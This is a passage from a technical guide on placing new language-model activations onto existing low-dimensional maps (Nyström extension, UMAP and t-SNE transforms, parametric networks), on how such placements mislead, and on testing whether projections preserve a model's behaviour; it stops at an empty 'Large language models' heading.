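A wider kernel reaches farther from the data but blurs fine detail. A circle of radius 1, densely and evenly covered with fitting points, shows this trade-off exactly. The eigenvectors are waves around the circle, such as cos θ, which rises and falls once, and cos 8θ, which does so eight times. The kernel is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is distance and σ is the kernel's width. The table gives the peak height of each extended wave outside the circle, relative to a height of 1 on the circle.

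| Wave | Kernel width | Eigenvalue (largest = 1) | Height 0.5 outside | Height 1 outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos θ | 1 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| cos 8θ | 1 | 0.00000008 | 14 | 62 |
| cos 8θ | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.0006 |

The wide kernel averages over several peaks and troughs of the fast wave, which nearly cancel. The eigenvalue is therefore tiny, and dividing by it makes the extended wave grow very large off the circle. Any reasonable cutoff δ would exclude this wave. The narrow kernel resolves the peaks and troughs, so its eigenvalue is acceptable, but its similarities vanish a short distance from the data, and so does the extended wave.

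Coifman and Lafon prove more generally that, for smooth surfaces, a function that varies with frequency ν along the data extends to a distance of order 1/ν from them. This is because a function can't be narrowly confined in both position and frequency, as in Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The distance is also shorter where the surface bends sharply. In a map of activations, the later axes have smaller eigenvalues and usually vary faster across the data, so they would also extend less far. For a casually worded question, an axis that separates medical prompts from legal ones might still work even if one that separates cardiology from neurology doesn't.

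In diffusion maps the kernel width is often written √ε. Long and Ferguson, citing earlier work, describe the Nyström extension as accurate for new points within √ε of the surface that the fitting points define, and poor beyond that. Their method speeds up placement by keeping only some fitting points as landmarks. One of their selection rules applies the √ε limit by requiring every fitting point to lie within that distance of a landmark, although they say a few multiples of √ε may be close enough in practice. On simulations of molecules, the landmark maps placed new points up to 50 times faster than maps built from the full data, with errors below 4% relative to those maps.

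A researcher can apply the same check to a new activation by dividing its distance to the nearest fitting point by the kernel width. The point at x = 5 is four widths away. But this ratio depends on the chosen width. *PCA-Based Out-of-Sample Extension for Dimensionality Reduction* (Aizenbud, Bermanis and Averbuch, 2015) lists the lack of a clear rule for choosing the width as one of the Nyström method's main disadvantages, because the output is sensitive to it. Repeating the whole analysis at half and double the width would show whether a conclusion depends on that choice.

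### When the mix of inputs changes

A placement can also be misleading even when every new point is close to the fitting set, because the map depends on how often each kind of input occurred in that set.

Suppose ten new points arrive, nine at 0 and one at 1. The Nyström formula puts each one exactly where it put the original fitting points with the same value. On the second axis, these two positions are equally far from zero, on opposite sides. A refit on the ten new points puts the points at 0 about 14 times closer to zero on that axis than the point at 1. A researcher who had learned to read "near zero" as "between the two groups" would misread the refitted map. Each map is correct for the data it was fitted to, but the old one no longer describes how the current data vary.

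A batch of placements can reveal the change in mix, but a single placement can't, because its distances and total similarities look normal. The eigenvectors are perpendicular, so the product of a point's first and second coordinates averages zero over the fitting set, and this average should stay near zero on new data with the same mix. On the nine-to-one mix it is 0.4. A large average is good evidence that the mix has changed, though an average near zero doesn't prove that it hasn't.

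Diffusion maps include an optional correction for density. It estimates the density at each point from the point's total similarity, divides each similarity by the estimates for both points, and then normalises the rows. Mahler and colleagues explain that with many points and a narrow kernel, the corrected map depends only on the shape of the surface, not on how densely the data cover each part. Neither condition holds in the two-point example, where the correction reduces the factor of 14 only to about 9. The correction also can't supply the shape of a region where the fitting set has no points.

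When a density-corrected map is extended to new activations, its density estimates still rely on the original sample, so the map does not adapt however many new activations arrive. *Data-driven Reduction of Transfer Operators for Particle Clustering Dynamics* (2026), which uses the Nyström formula to place new particle configurations, estimates the density at a new point by summing its similarities to the original data. *Deep Diffusion Maps* (2025) also computes its normalisation averages from the initial sample.

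### Axes that rotate between fits

A refit can also differ from the old map because two eigenvalues are nearly equal. If a similarity table has eigenvalues of 2.00 and 1.98, a change of 0.01 that mixes the two eigenvectors turns both axes by 22.5 degrees. With eigenvalues of 2.00 and 1.00, the same change would turn them by only 0.6 degrees.

The Davis–Kahan theorem limits this rotation. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014) shows that the sine of the angle between an old and a new eigenvector is at most twice the size of the change divided by the gap to the nearest other eigenvalue. For a change of 0.01 and a gap of 0.02, this bound equals 1, so it doesn't exclude any angle. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) notes that the classical bound is sharp, but proves a tighter one for changes unrelated to the structure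 of the table. Randomly swapping some prompts for others of the same kind may come close to that case. Adding a new kind of prompt probably doesn't, because it changes whole blocks of similarities together, so the classical bound is safer there.

This rotation doesn't make a placement on the old map wrong, because the formula extends the old axes consistently. But it can cause problems when someone names an axis, for example "refusal", and then looks for the same axis in a refit. The eigenvalues show which axes are at risk of rotating.

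### Which repair addresses which failure

Several methods replace or modify the Nyström formula. The table shows where each one places the point x = 5 on an axis where the fitting points x = 0 and x = 1 have coordinates 1 and −1. All of them correctly place the midpoint, x = 0.5, at 0.

| Method | Protection against small eigenvalues | Kernel width | Coordinate of the point at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
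| Nyström with normalised rows | None | Fixed | −3.99 |
| Multiscale extension (δ = 0.1) | Cutoff | Chosen separately for each eigenvector | −0.19 |
| Laplacian pyramids (widths 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on) | Uses no eigenvalues | Starts wide, then narrows | −1.91 |
| Local least squares (radius 1) | Uses no eigenvalues | Fixed radius | None, because no fitting point is close enough |
| Gaussian process regression (width 1) | Optional noise term | Fixed here | −0.001, with variance 1.00 |

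Coifman and Lafon propose **multiscale extension**, which extends each eigenvector with the widest kernel that can do so within the cutoff. The more slowly an eigenvector varies, the farther from the data it can be extended. This deals with small eigenvalues and the choice of kernel width, but a distant point's coordinates still shrink towards zero.

**Laplacian pyramids**, a method by Rabin and Coifman, avoid eigenvalues. They first estimate the new point's coordinates as a weighted average of the fitting points' coordinates, using a wide kernel. They do the same for each fitting point, record the errors, and add a weighted average of those errors to the new point's estimate, using a narrower kernel. Each further round adds finer detail. *Data-driven prediction strategies for low-frequency patterns of North Pacific climate variability* (2015) recommends the method for functions that need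 many eigenvectors, and considers geometric harmonics well suited to the eigenvectors themselves. Pyramids therefore have less of an advantage for map coordinates than for something like a harm score.

The choice of widths still matters. Leeb (2019), in *Properties of Laplacian Pyramids for Extension and Denoising*, extended a wave with five cycles from 16 evenly spaced points on a circle. The error over the whole circle was 21% when the width kept halving and 0.6% when it stopped shrinking at 1/2, though the second version needed 136 rounds instead of 6. Both versions matched the 16 known values almost perfectly, so a perfect fit at those points doesn't show that the extension is accurate between them. *Auto-adaptative Laplacian Pyramids for High-dimensional Data Analysis* (2013) instead uses an approximate leave-one-out test during fitting to choose when to stop.

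Leeb also proves that the extended values can't exceed a multiple of the largest fitting value. This multiple grows with the ratio of the starting width to the smallest distance between two fitting points. The guarantee may be weak for activations, because a single pair of near-duplicates makes the ratio very large.

Aizenbud and colleagues' **local least squares** method uses only the fitting points within a fixed radius and gives closer ones more weight. If every point of the surface has a fitting point within distance r, and the map never stretches distances by more than a factor K, the error is at most 3Kr. The bound covers only new points on that surface. For points off the surface, the method returns a residual that measures how much the neighbours' coordinates disagree. In a test on computer-network records, one known anomaly had a residual more than 400 times the average. That is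 encouraging, but one anomaly is too few to estimate how many the method would miss.

**Gaussian process regression** treats the coordinate as an unknown random function whose values at similar inputs are strongly correlated, and returns a best guess and a variance. Without a noise term, the guess is exactly the plain Nyström coordinate, so it has the same faults. Adding a noise term γ changes the divisor from λₖ to λₖ + γ, which limits the amplification but also shrinks the later coordinates.

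The real gain is the variance, which equals the part of a new point's similarity to itself that its coordinates do not reproduce. It is 0.030 for the midpoint and 1.00, the highest possible value, for the point at 5, so it separates two points that look the same on the second axis. *Gaussian Process Regression for Out-of-Sample Extension* (2016) uses it to measure how abnormal a new point is. In *Learning Manifolds from Non-stationary Streaming Data*, Mahapatra and Chandola (2018) applied the idea to a version of Isomap for data that arrive continuously, and found that the variance effectively detected changes in the distribution on several synthetic and real data sets.

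However, this variance depends only on where the inputs lie, so it stays low when familiar inputs appear in new proportions. The other methods in the table don't correct for such a change either, because they all approximate the coordinates of the old map. If the mix of prompts has changed and the researcher wants to know how the current activations vary, they have to refit the map.

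## Placing new activations with a trained network or with UMAP's transform

The Nyström formula extends only maps whose coordinates are eigenvectors, so it can't add points to a plot made with t-SNE or UMAP. To add a new activation to such a plot, a researcher can keep the old points fixed and search for a good position for the new one, or train a neural network to compute positions from activations. Either method can give an ordinary-looking position to an activation unlike anything in the fitting set.

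### What t-SNE and UMAP optimise

Both methods link each fitting point to its nearest neighbours, then arrange the points so that linked ones are close together and unlinked ones are apart. Sainburg, McInnes and Gentner (2020), in *Parametric UMAP embeddings for representation and semi-supervised learning*, set out the two methods side by side. In UMAP, the strength of the link from point i to one of its k nearest neighbours j is

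pⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−(d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here d is the distance between the original points, ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, and σᵢ is a scale that UMAP adjusts until the k strengths add up to log₂ k. The nearest neighbour therefore gets strength 1, however far away it is. UMAP combines the strengths in the two directions into one, pᵢⱼ = pⱼ|ᵢ + pᵢ|ⱼ − pⱼ|ᵢ pᵢ|ⱼ, which is 0 for unlinked pairs.

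On the map, the closeness of two positions is

qᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + a‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²ᵇ)

where a and b control how tightly points can pack. UMAP moves the positions to reduce a cross-entropy loss. Without the terms that don't depend on the positions, it is

L = −Σ [ pᵢⱼ log qᵢⱼ + (1 − pᵢⱼ) log(1 − qᵢⱼ) ]

The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked points apart. With a = b = 1, for example, moving a fully linked pair from distance 3 to distance 1 lowers its loss from 2.30 to 0.69, while the same move raises an unlinked pair's loss from 0.11 to 0.69.

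Nearly all pairs of points are unlinked, so computing every push between them would be slow. UMAP uses *negative sampling* instead. Each time it pulls a point towards a neighbour, it pushes the point away from a few others chosen at random, usually five.

The loss in t-SNE also amounts to pulls and pushes between points, but t-SNE scales the closeness values to add up to 1 over all pairs, so each value depends on the position of every point.

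### Optimising a position against a frozen map

The standard UMAP software, umap-learn, adds new points with a function called transform, which Islam and Fleischer (2026) describe in *On Out-of-sample Embedding in UMAP*. Transform finds the new point's k nearest neighbours in the fitting set, computes the strength of its link to each, and scales these strengths to add up to 1. It then repeatedly pulls the new point towards a neighbour and pushes it away from random fitting points, while all the fitting points stay where they are. The openTSNE software does much the same for t-SNE.

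This procedure makes the link strengths always add up to 1, so their total is the same for an activation 500 units from its neighbours as for one 5 units away. In the Nyström formula, the total similarity would be lower for the distant activation, which would indicate that it was unfamiliar. New points also have no links to each other, as *Out-of-Core Dimensionality Reduction for Large Data via Out-of-Sample Extensions* (2024) points out. This keeps a placement from depending on the rest of the batch, but it also leaves a thousand activations of a new kind without links to pull them into their own cluster.

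UMAP's transform can work very well when the new data resemble the fitting data. umap-learn's *Transforming New Data with UMAP* fits a two-dimensional map to three quarters of a small collection of handwritten digits and places the remaining quarter on it. A nearest-neighbour classifier using only the map positions classified 98.4% of the held-out digits correctly, the same as with the original images.

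UMAP's transform needs a large enough fitting set to place new points well. *Out-of-Core Dimensionality Reduction for Large Data via Out-of-Sample Extensions* measures how many of each point's 100 nearest neighbours are still among its 100 nearest on the map. For 2.1 million points from a simulated tornado, the share was 3.6% when the paper fitted UMAP to 4,096 points and used transform to place the rest. It rose to 36.3% with 262,144 fitting points, close to the 37.0% from fitting all the points together. Small fitting sets also produced tighter, more distinct clusters, so sharp clusters in a plot of activations may partly reflect a small fitting set.

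### Training a network on the same loss

Parametric t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten introduced in 2009, trains a neural network to minimise the t-SNE loss. Each closeness value depends on the positions of all the points, so an exact training step would have to run the whole fitting set through the network. Parametric t-SNE avoids this by splitting the data into large batches, of 5,000 points in the original paper, and building a separate graph for each, so it ignores links between points in different batches.

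UMAP doesn't scale its closeness values over all pairs, so Sainburg and colleagues could train a network on small batches from a single graph of the whole fitting set. Their parametric UMAP replaces each free position yᵢ with the network's output f(xᵢ; θ), where θ stands for the network's weights:

qᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + a‖f(xᵢ; θ) − f(xⱼ; θ)‖²ᵇ)

The loss L is otherwise unchanged. Training works as follows:

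1. Build the graph of link strengths for the fitting set once.
2. Draw a batch of linked pairs, choosing strong links more often.
3. For each pair (i, j), draw a few random points m and treat them as unlinked to i.
4. Run all these points through the network and add up −log qᵢⱼ − Σₘ log(1 − qᵢₘ) over the batch.
5. Adjust θ slightly to reduce this sum, then go back to step 2.

Once the network is trained, the researcher can discard the graph and the fitting points, because the network computes a new activation's position as f(x; θ). Islam and Fleischer timed both methods on an ordinary processor, placing one digit image at a time. UMAP's transform took 490 milliseconds per image, and a trained network took 0.5 milliseconds.

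Another method, indirect training, fits an ordinary map first and then trains a network to reproduce its positions with the smallest squared error. This works for any kind of map, including Laplacian eigenmaps. Sainburg and colleagues argue that direct training is better when the network is small, because it optimizes over maps the network can produce, while indirect training may aim for a map the network can't reproduce. In Islam and Fleischer's test on new digit images, a classifier using the five nearest points on the map had an error rate of 7.2% with indirect training, 5.0% with direct training and 4.2% with the two losses added together.

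### A digit missing from the fitting set

In umap-learn's *Transforming New Data with Parametric UMAP*, the developers tested what happens to a kind of input missing from the fitting set. They took 60,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image, and split them into two halves. Removing every 2 from the first half left 26,995 images for fitting. They then used transform to place the 30,000 images in the second half, about 3,000 of which were 2s.

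The familiar digits landed in the right clusters. Many of the 2s landed on top of clusters of other digits, and some were scattered between them. This is expected, because the procedure pulls each 2 towards the most similar images of other digits and never towards another 2. Parametric UMAP had a similar problem. Its training loss had never included a 2, so the network had not been trained to separate 2s from other digits. Similarly, if someone fits a map to activations from medical and legal prompts and then adds activations from computer code, the code could spread over the medical and legal clusters. They could then wrongly conclude that the model represents code in the same way as medical or legal text.

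One advantage of a network is that it can be trained further. The developers retrained theirs on the second half of the images, plus 269 images (1%) from the first half that served as *landmarks*. These landmarks hold an existing map in place, unlike those in Isomap. The developers added a penalty to the loss for the distance between each landmark's current and original positions, with a weight of 0.01. UMAP's loss depends only on distances between points, so without this penalty the whole map could drift or rotate during retraining.

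After retraining, the 2s formed their own cluster and the other clusters stayed roughly in place. The loss jumped when the new images were added, then settled near its level from the first training. This suggests the landmarks were not distorting the map much.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from plots of a single, easy example. The second half also contained about 27,000 images of the other nine digits, which helped preserve the old clusters. A researcher who has only the new kind of prompt should probably mix in far more than 1% of the old activations, and umap-learn's developers suggest adding more if the results are poor. They also knew from the labels which images were new. With unlabelled activations, a researcher might not notice from the first plot that anything needed repair.

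### New points at the edges of clusters

UMAP's transform can place even familiar inputs slightly wrong. When it puts a new point in the middle of a cluster, the random pushes come from all sides and roughly cancel. Near the edge, most of them come from the same side, so they move the point outwards and sometimes out of the cluster. Islam and Fleischer call this the *repulsion effect*.

To measure it, they drew an outline around a group of points, shrank it by 5% towards the centre and counted the new points outside the smaller outline. As a baseline, they fitted a map to the old and new points together. They tested one cluster in MNIST, mostly 1s, and the whole map of a set of chest X-rays.

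| How the new points got their positions | New points at the edge, MNIST 1s | New points at the edge, X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted together with the old points | 49 | 76 |
| Transform, 5 pushes per pull (default) | 104 | 245 |
| Transform, 3 pushes per pull | 75 | 79 |
| Transform, 1 push per pull | 48 | 30 |
| Network trained on the UMAP loss | 51 | 78 |

The X-ray result is more relevant to interpretability because an image-recognition network computed the 1,024 numbers representing each X-ray. With the default setting, 12% of the 2,000 new X-rays were at the edge, compared with 4% in the joint fit. Using fewer pushes per pull reduces the effect, but the best number differs between the two data sets, and with one push per pull, too few X-rays were at the edge. A researcher can choose the number by holding back some familiar activations and comparing their placement with their placement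 in a joint fit.

The repulsion effect matters most when someone interprets positions within a cluster. A new prompt at the edge of a "harmful" cluster may look like a borderline case even though the random pushes put it there. The effect matters less for telling clusters apart. On MNIST, the five-neighbour classifier had a 4.7% error rate with either five pushes or one.

### What a trained network loses

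The trained network avoids the repulsion effect because it needs no pushes after training. Sainburg and colleagues had found parametric and ordinary UMAP about equally good on several measures, but Huang, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Navigating the Effect of Parametrization for Dimensionality Reduction*, dispute that the two are equivalent. They compared four methods with and without a network and found that the networks preserved the overall arrangement but lost local detail. On MNIST, the networks crowded together clusters that ordinary maps separated cleanly, and blurred their boundaries.

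Their explanation is that the networks push unlinked points apart too weakly. For images of 3s and 8s, which look alike, they measured the ratio of the average distance between random pairs to the average distance between neighbours. It was smaller in the maps from networks. This is probably because all points share the network's weights. Pushing one 3 away from one 8 changes weights that also determine where similar images go, so similar inputs tend to stay together, whereas points with free positions can move individually. Using more than three layers helped little.

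The network's training loss also matters. In UMAP, the repulsion between two points depends only on the distance between them, so it is strong when they are too close. In losses closer to that of t-SNE, the repulsion also depends on the other pairs in the batch, which can weaken it. A classifier using the ten nearest points on the map got 96.5% of MNIST images right with parametric UMAP and 83.0% with a parametric relative of t-SNE.

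Huang and colleagues' own method, ParamRepulsor, adds stronger pushes between similar points that aren't neighbours. For each point, it draws six others at random and pushes away the second closest, which is often similar enough to be confused with the point but, in a large data set, is very rarely one of its true neighbours. ParamRepulsor had the highest accuracy on 10 of 14 data sets. On images of clothing, it reached 77.8%, compared with 73.3% for parametric UMAP. But on the only text collection, it reached 46.0%, compared with 50.5% for parametric UMAP, so it isn't clearly the better choice for language-model activations.

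These accuracies come from points that helped to fit the map, and accuracy can be lower for new points. In *FloDR*, Baraka and Probst (2026) tested a mapping method based on a network that can also run backwards. Across four benchmark data sets, only 7% to 12% of held-out points' 15 nearest neighbours were still among the 15 nearest on the map, compared with 43% in a fit to all the MNIST images they used. The order of distances was preserved much better. They say neighbours are lost because training constrains the network only at the fitting points.

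Baraka and Probst recovered many of the lost neighbours by starting each new point at the network's output and then pulling it towards its 15 nearest fitting points on the frozen map, without pushing it away from any points. This preserved more neighbours than UMAP's transform but fewer than openTSNE on all seven data sets they tried. Three of the four benchmarks had only 4,000 fitting points, so a network trained on many more activations might need less correction.

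Islam and Fleischer's results on new points are more favourable to networks. On the X-rays, the five-neighbour classifier had an error rate of 16.2% with a directly trained network and 19.1% with UMAP's transform. On MNIST, the network was slightly worse, at 5.0% against 4.7%. Neither method is reliably more accurate, so both are worth testing on held-back prompts.

### Exaggerated clusters and hidden outliers

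A new activation can also be in the right place on a map that misrepresents the fitting set. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that a t-SNE plot doesn't show how well separated the clusters are in the original data. The main reason is that t-SNE ignores any constant added to all the squared distances. It computes the similarity of j to i as

exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₘ exp(−dᵢₘ² / 2σᵢ²)

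Adding C to every squared distance multiplies the top and each term of the bottom of t-SNE's similarity formula by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), so the factor cancels. Suppose squared distances are 1 within clusters and 4 between them, which makes distances between clusters twice those within. Adding 100 makes the squared distances 101 and 104, so distances between clusters are only 1.5% larger. Both data sets have exactly the same possible t-SNE plots. Bergam and colleagues built such an "impostor" for a real data set of 2,638 cells, and its plot was almost indistinguishable from the original's.

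t-SNE also limits how far outliers can sit from the other points. In a large data set, the gap can't be more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest of the plot, however extreme the outlier is, and in practice it was rarely more than 0.2 times that width. This happens because the scaling in the formula above gives even a very distant point a full set of similarities to its nearest neighbours. In a sample of 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 were fraudulent and lay well outside the rest. PCA kept most of these separate, but t-SNE mixed them with the legitimate records.

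In a test closer to interpretability work, Bergam and colleagues added 1,100 far outliers to a dataset of 2,225 BBC news articles, each represented by 1,024 numbers from the language model RoBERTa. The topic clusters in the t-SNE plot did not get worse, even though a third of the points were now outliers. By contrast, 220 points designed to disrupt the plot halved its silhouette score, which measures how cleanly the topics separate.

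Such disruptive points can lie in the middle of the data. In 2,000 dimensions, two random points from the same round cluster are about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the cluster's centre. A point near the average of the data can therefore become the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. In one test, a single point at the average of 400 others destroyed two clear clusters.

UMAP has some of the same faults as t-SNE. In Bergam and colleagues' comparison, it also produced clear clusters for the impostor data, although their positions changed. A single disruptive point had less effect than in t-SNE, but several could still change the clusters considerably. The comparison did not include far outliers.

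### UMAP plots of language-model activations

With language models, UMAP can exaggerate outliers instead of hiding them. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, ran passages from old books through GPT-2 Large and LLaMa-7B. They plotted the updates that the attention and feed-forward parts of middle layers add to each activation. For LLaMa, they fitted UMAP to a random 100,000 of about 5.8 million such vectors and used transform to place another 500,000.

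The two kinds of update occupied separate regions in every run, for both models. The GPT-2 plots were also very stable in other respects, but some of the LLaMa plots contained a few distant outliers that compressed nearly everything else into a small area. Many plots had no outliers when Ning and colleagues fitted UMAP to 100,000 vectors, but nearly every plot had extreme ones when they fitted it to 500,000. They placed 500,000 vectors in both cases, so the difference came from the fitting set.

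They ruled out several explanations. They had measured similarity by direction only, so very long vectors could not be the cause. Vectors with almost no length can point in a meaningless direction, but the shortest had length 0.87, compared with a median of 5.73. Placing the same vectors they used for fitting made no noticeable difference. In one fit, they searched 15 of the 64 passages and found 138 outliers, 137 of them in a single passage. All came from punctuation or formatting tokens, mostly a vertical bar, but the same tokens elsewhere were not outliers. An outlier from one passage was nearly perpendicular to one from another, but the two almost overlapped on the map, so someone reading the plot would have taken them for near-identical vectors.

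Ning and colleagues suggest that a few rare vectors might distort the map whenever the fitting set includes them. Forty such vectors would roughly fit the pattern, because half of all samples of 100,000 would miss all forty, but only 3% of samples of 500,000 would. The visible outliers seem too numerous to be these vectors, though. If outliers were as common in all 64 passages as in the 15, there would be about 590 of them, and a sample of 100,000 would almost never miss them all. The cause is still unknown.

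A larger fitting set therefore doesn't guarantee a more stable map, even if it preserves neighbours better. It is safer to fit the map several times, to different samples of different sizes, and to rely only on patterns that appear every time. Here, the two kinds of update are separated in every map, but an outlier's distance from the rest changes from map to map.

### Choosing between the three methods

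If a conclusion depends on distances or on the value along an axis, a map with a Nyström extension is a better choice than t-SNE or UMAP. Its eigenvalues and total similarities give some warning of a bad placement. When straight directions are enough, plain PCA is simpler. None of these maps shows that the model uses the structure in the plot; showing that requires a test on the model itself.

t-SNE and UMAP are more suitable for finding groups of similar activations. For a few thousand new activations on an existing plot, optimising against the frozen map is the simplest option, since it requires no training. With UMAP, the researcher should try fewer pushes per pull and compare a sample of the placements with a joint fit. The comparison should look at which points are neighbours, not at their coordinates.

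A trained network makes more sense than transform when activations keep arriving. At the speeds Islam and Fleischer measured, transform would take almost six days to place a million points one after another, or about an hour and a half in parallel, while a network placing them one after another would take about nine minutes. Before relying on the network, the researcher should check how many neighbours it preserves for whole prompts held out of training. If it preserves too few, a short optimisation against the frozen map, starting from the network's output, may recover some of the lost neighbours.

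Before placing new activations with any of these methods, it helps to measure the distance in the original space from each one to the nearest activation used to fit the map. Held-out prompts similar to those used for fitting show what distance is normal. If many new activations are much farther away, a joint refit or retraining with landmarks may let them form their own cluster. If only a few are, listing them separately is better than plotting them, because the map could put them on top of a cluster they don't belong to.

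## Testing whether a low-dimensional projection still predicts the model's behaviour

A linear projection gives exact coordinates for any new activation, but the part of the activation it leaves out may determine the model's output. Researchers can check this by removing that part and running the model. If the output doesn't change, the remaining dimensions were enough for that input.

### Replacing activations and rerunning the model

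The test has four steps.

1. Run the model on familiar prompts, collect the activations at one layer, and fit the projection. This gives the average activation μ and k directions, the columns of U.
2. Run the model on a test prompt and replace each activation h at that layer with its projected version, ĥ = μ + UUᵀ(h − μ).
3. Let the later layers compute the output from ĥ.
4. Compare this output with the original model's, both on held-out familiar prompts and on shifted ones.

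The vector ĥ has as many entries as h, so the later layers can process it, but it varies along only k directions. The later layers may also depend on μ, the part that all activations share. Adding μ back ensures that removing it can't be the cause of a change in the output.

Step 4 compares the simplified model with the original rather than with the correct answer, because a simplified model that is right where the original is wrong describes the original poorly. One common measure is the share of tokens for which both models make the same prediction. Another is the rise in perplexity, which measures uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

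Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, applied this kind of replacement to networks that predict properties of atomic nuclei. A fairly small number of principal components recovered most of the accuracy, which the team took as evidence that the components are meaningful. That inference is reasonable for the nuclei they tested, but an intervention like this supports a claim only about the set of prompts it was tried on, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. The shifted prompts in step 4 widen that set.

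Even if a projection predicts the model's behaviour on shifted prompts, this shows only that its k directions carry enough information for that prediction. Someone could still misinterpret what the directions mean.

### What a four-dimensional projection lost in the bracket task

Friedman and colleagues ran the full test on two-layer models trained on 200,000 sequences of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. The models had to predict closing brackets. After `([]{[]}`, for example, the only correct closing bracket is `)`, because only the round bracket at the start is still open.

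A model can solve this by tracking depth, the number of brackets currently open. The first layer of the trained models roughly computed the depth at each position, and the second layer used attention to find the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. Attention computes a *query* vector at the current position and a *key* vector at each position up to it. The larger the dot product of the query with a key, the more information comes from that key's position.

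Friedman and colleagues collected the second layer's keys and queries, vectors of 32 numbers each, from 1,000 training sequences. They simplified these vectors in two ways, by projecting them onto the leading directions and by clustering, which sorts the vectors into groups and replaces each one with the average of the nearest group. Clustering is attractive for interpretation because it gives a short list of cases. With 16 clusters, most query clusters corresponded to a narrow range of depths, and the nearest key cluster usually contained the same depths.

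They tested the simplified models on three kinds of sequence:

- **Familiar patterns** used an arrangement of opening and closing brackets from the training data, with different bracket types.
- **New patterns** used arrangements absent from the training data. Friedman and colleagues tested short and long ones separately, because the familiar patterns were all short.
- **Deeper nesting** went up to 20 levels.

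A four-dimensional projection nearly matched the original model on familiar patterns but not on new ones. It also matched the original less closely on deeper nesting, where the original models were about 75% accurate. Clustering showed the same gaps. At nesting depths of 11 and 12, the original often found the right bracket when even an eight-dimensional projection did not.

The errors suggest that the projection had kept whether the depth was odd or even, which one of the leading directions encoded. When the simplified model attended to the wrong position, that position was generally too early by an even number of positions. Knowing whether the depth is odd or even rules out many wrong brackets and may leave only one plausible candidate in a short, familiar sequence. A longer or deeper sequence has more brackets at depths 3, 5 and 7, and telling them apart requires finer distinctions, which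 were in the dimensions that the projection had dropped.

A researcher who studied only the projection would have concluded that the model generalises worse than it does. But the projection reproduced some of the model's mistakes at depths within the training range, so it was a useful description there.

### A simplification that did better than the model

Friedman and colleagues also tried *hard attention*, a simplification that needs no fitting data. The original second layer gives most of its attention to one bracket and spreads a little over the others. Hard attention gives all of it to the highest-scoring bracket.

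The version with hard attention closely matched the original model on familiar and new patterns. On deeper nesting it was slightly more accurate than the original, mainly at the greatest depths. In many of these cases the original gave the correct bracket the most attention but gave enough to other brackets to make its prediction wrong. Hard attention removed this error, so a researcher relying on the hard-attention version would have overestimated the original's accuracy on deeper nesting.

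A simplification can therefore fail on new inputs even if it wasn't fitted to data. Testing one kind of shift also wasn't enough, since hard attention passed on new patterns but failed on deeper ones.

### Code in an unfamiliar programming language

The bracket task is artificial, so Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on models that predict the next character of computer code. Each model had four layers, with four attention heads (separate attention calculations) per layer. The researchers trained the models on Java functions with at most three levels of nesting, then projected the keys and queries of one head at a time.

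Agreement with the original model was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords. One head that stood out seemed to copy earlier text. If `customerName` has already appeared and the function now reads `custo`, such a head raises the probability of `m`. When only 16 of this head's 64 dimensions were kept, agreement on repeated names was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the unseen languages.

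Deeper nesting in Java caused no visible gap. Friedman and colleagues suggest that other cues in real code help predict the next bracket, so a slightly wrong attention pattern matters less. On a third task, translating short instructions into commands, they found no gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, but a small one when the sequences were longer than in training.

The size of the gap thus depends on how precisely the model has to use the simplified part. These models were small, and when only one head is simplified, the other heads can still compensate. Friedman and colleagues expect that simplifying a whole circuit at once could make the gap larger.

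### Why variance is a poor guide to importance

PCA ranks directions by variance, but a network can depend just as much on a direction with little variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) show this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained small networks to output two facts about a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy fact was the value of one entry, and the hard fact was whether the sum of four other entries was odd.

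The networks learned to report both facts perfectly on test data, but the easy fact accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two principal components, the network still reported the easy fact perfectly but was at chance on the hard one. Performance on the hard fact rose above chance only when they kept at least four components. In networks trained on additional easy facts, the hard fact appeared in even later components.

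Part of the reason is that networks learn easy facts first. Training on the hard fact first narrowed the difference but didn't remove it. A property present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%. In some image networks, though, shape took up more variance than colour despite being harder to learn, and one combination of training settings slightly favoured the hard fact. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias towards easy facts by assuming that low-variance directions always represent the harder facts.

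A small example shows how this could produce Friedman and colleagues' results. Suppose a model stores two numbers about a film review. The first, a, measures how favourable the wording is. The second, b, is 1 if the reviewer recommends the film and −1 if not. The model labels the review positive when a + 5b is above zero.

All the reviews in the fitting set are strongly worded, so a is 10 or −10. Every combination of a and b is equally common. The variance of a is 100 and that of b is 1, so b accounts for about 1% of the total variance. A one-dimensional PCA keeps a and replaces b with its average, 0.

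| Review | a | b | Original score, a + 5b | Projected score, a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong praise, recommended | 10 | 1 | 15 | 10 |
| Strong praise, not recommended | 10 | −1 | 5 | 10 |
| Mild praise, not recommended | 2 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| Mild criticism, recommended | −2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

On strongly worded reviews, the two models always give the same label, because 5b is too small to change the sign. On mild reviews, where a is 2 or −2, the recommendation determines every label, and the projected model matches the original only half the time. The variable b takes the same two values as before.

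### Large language models

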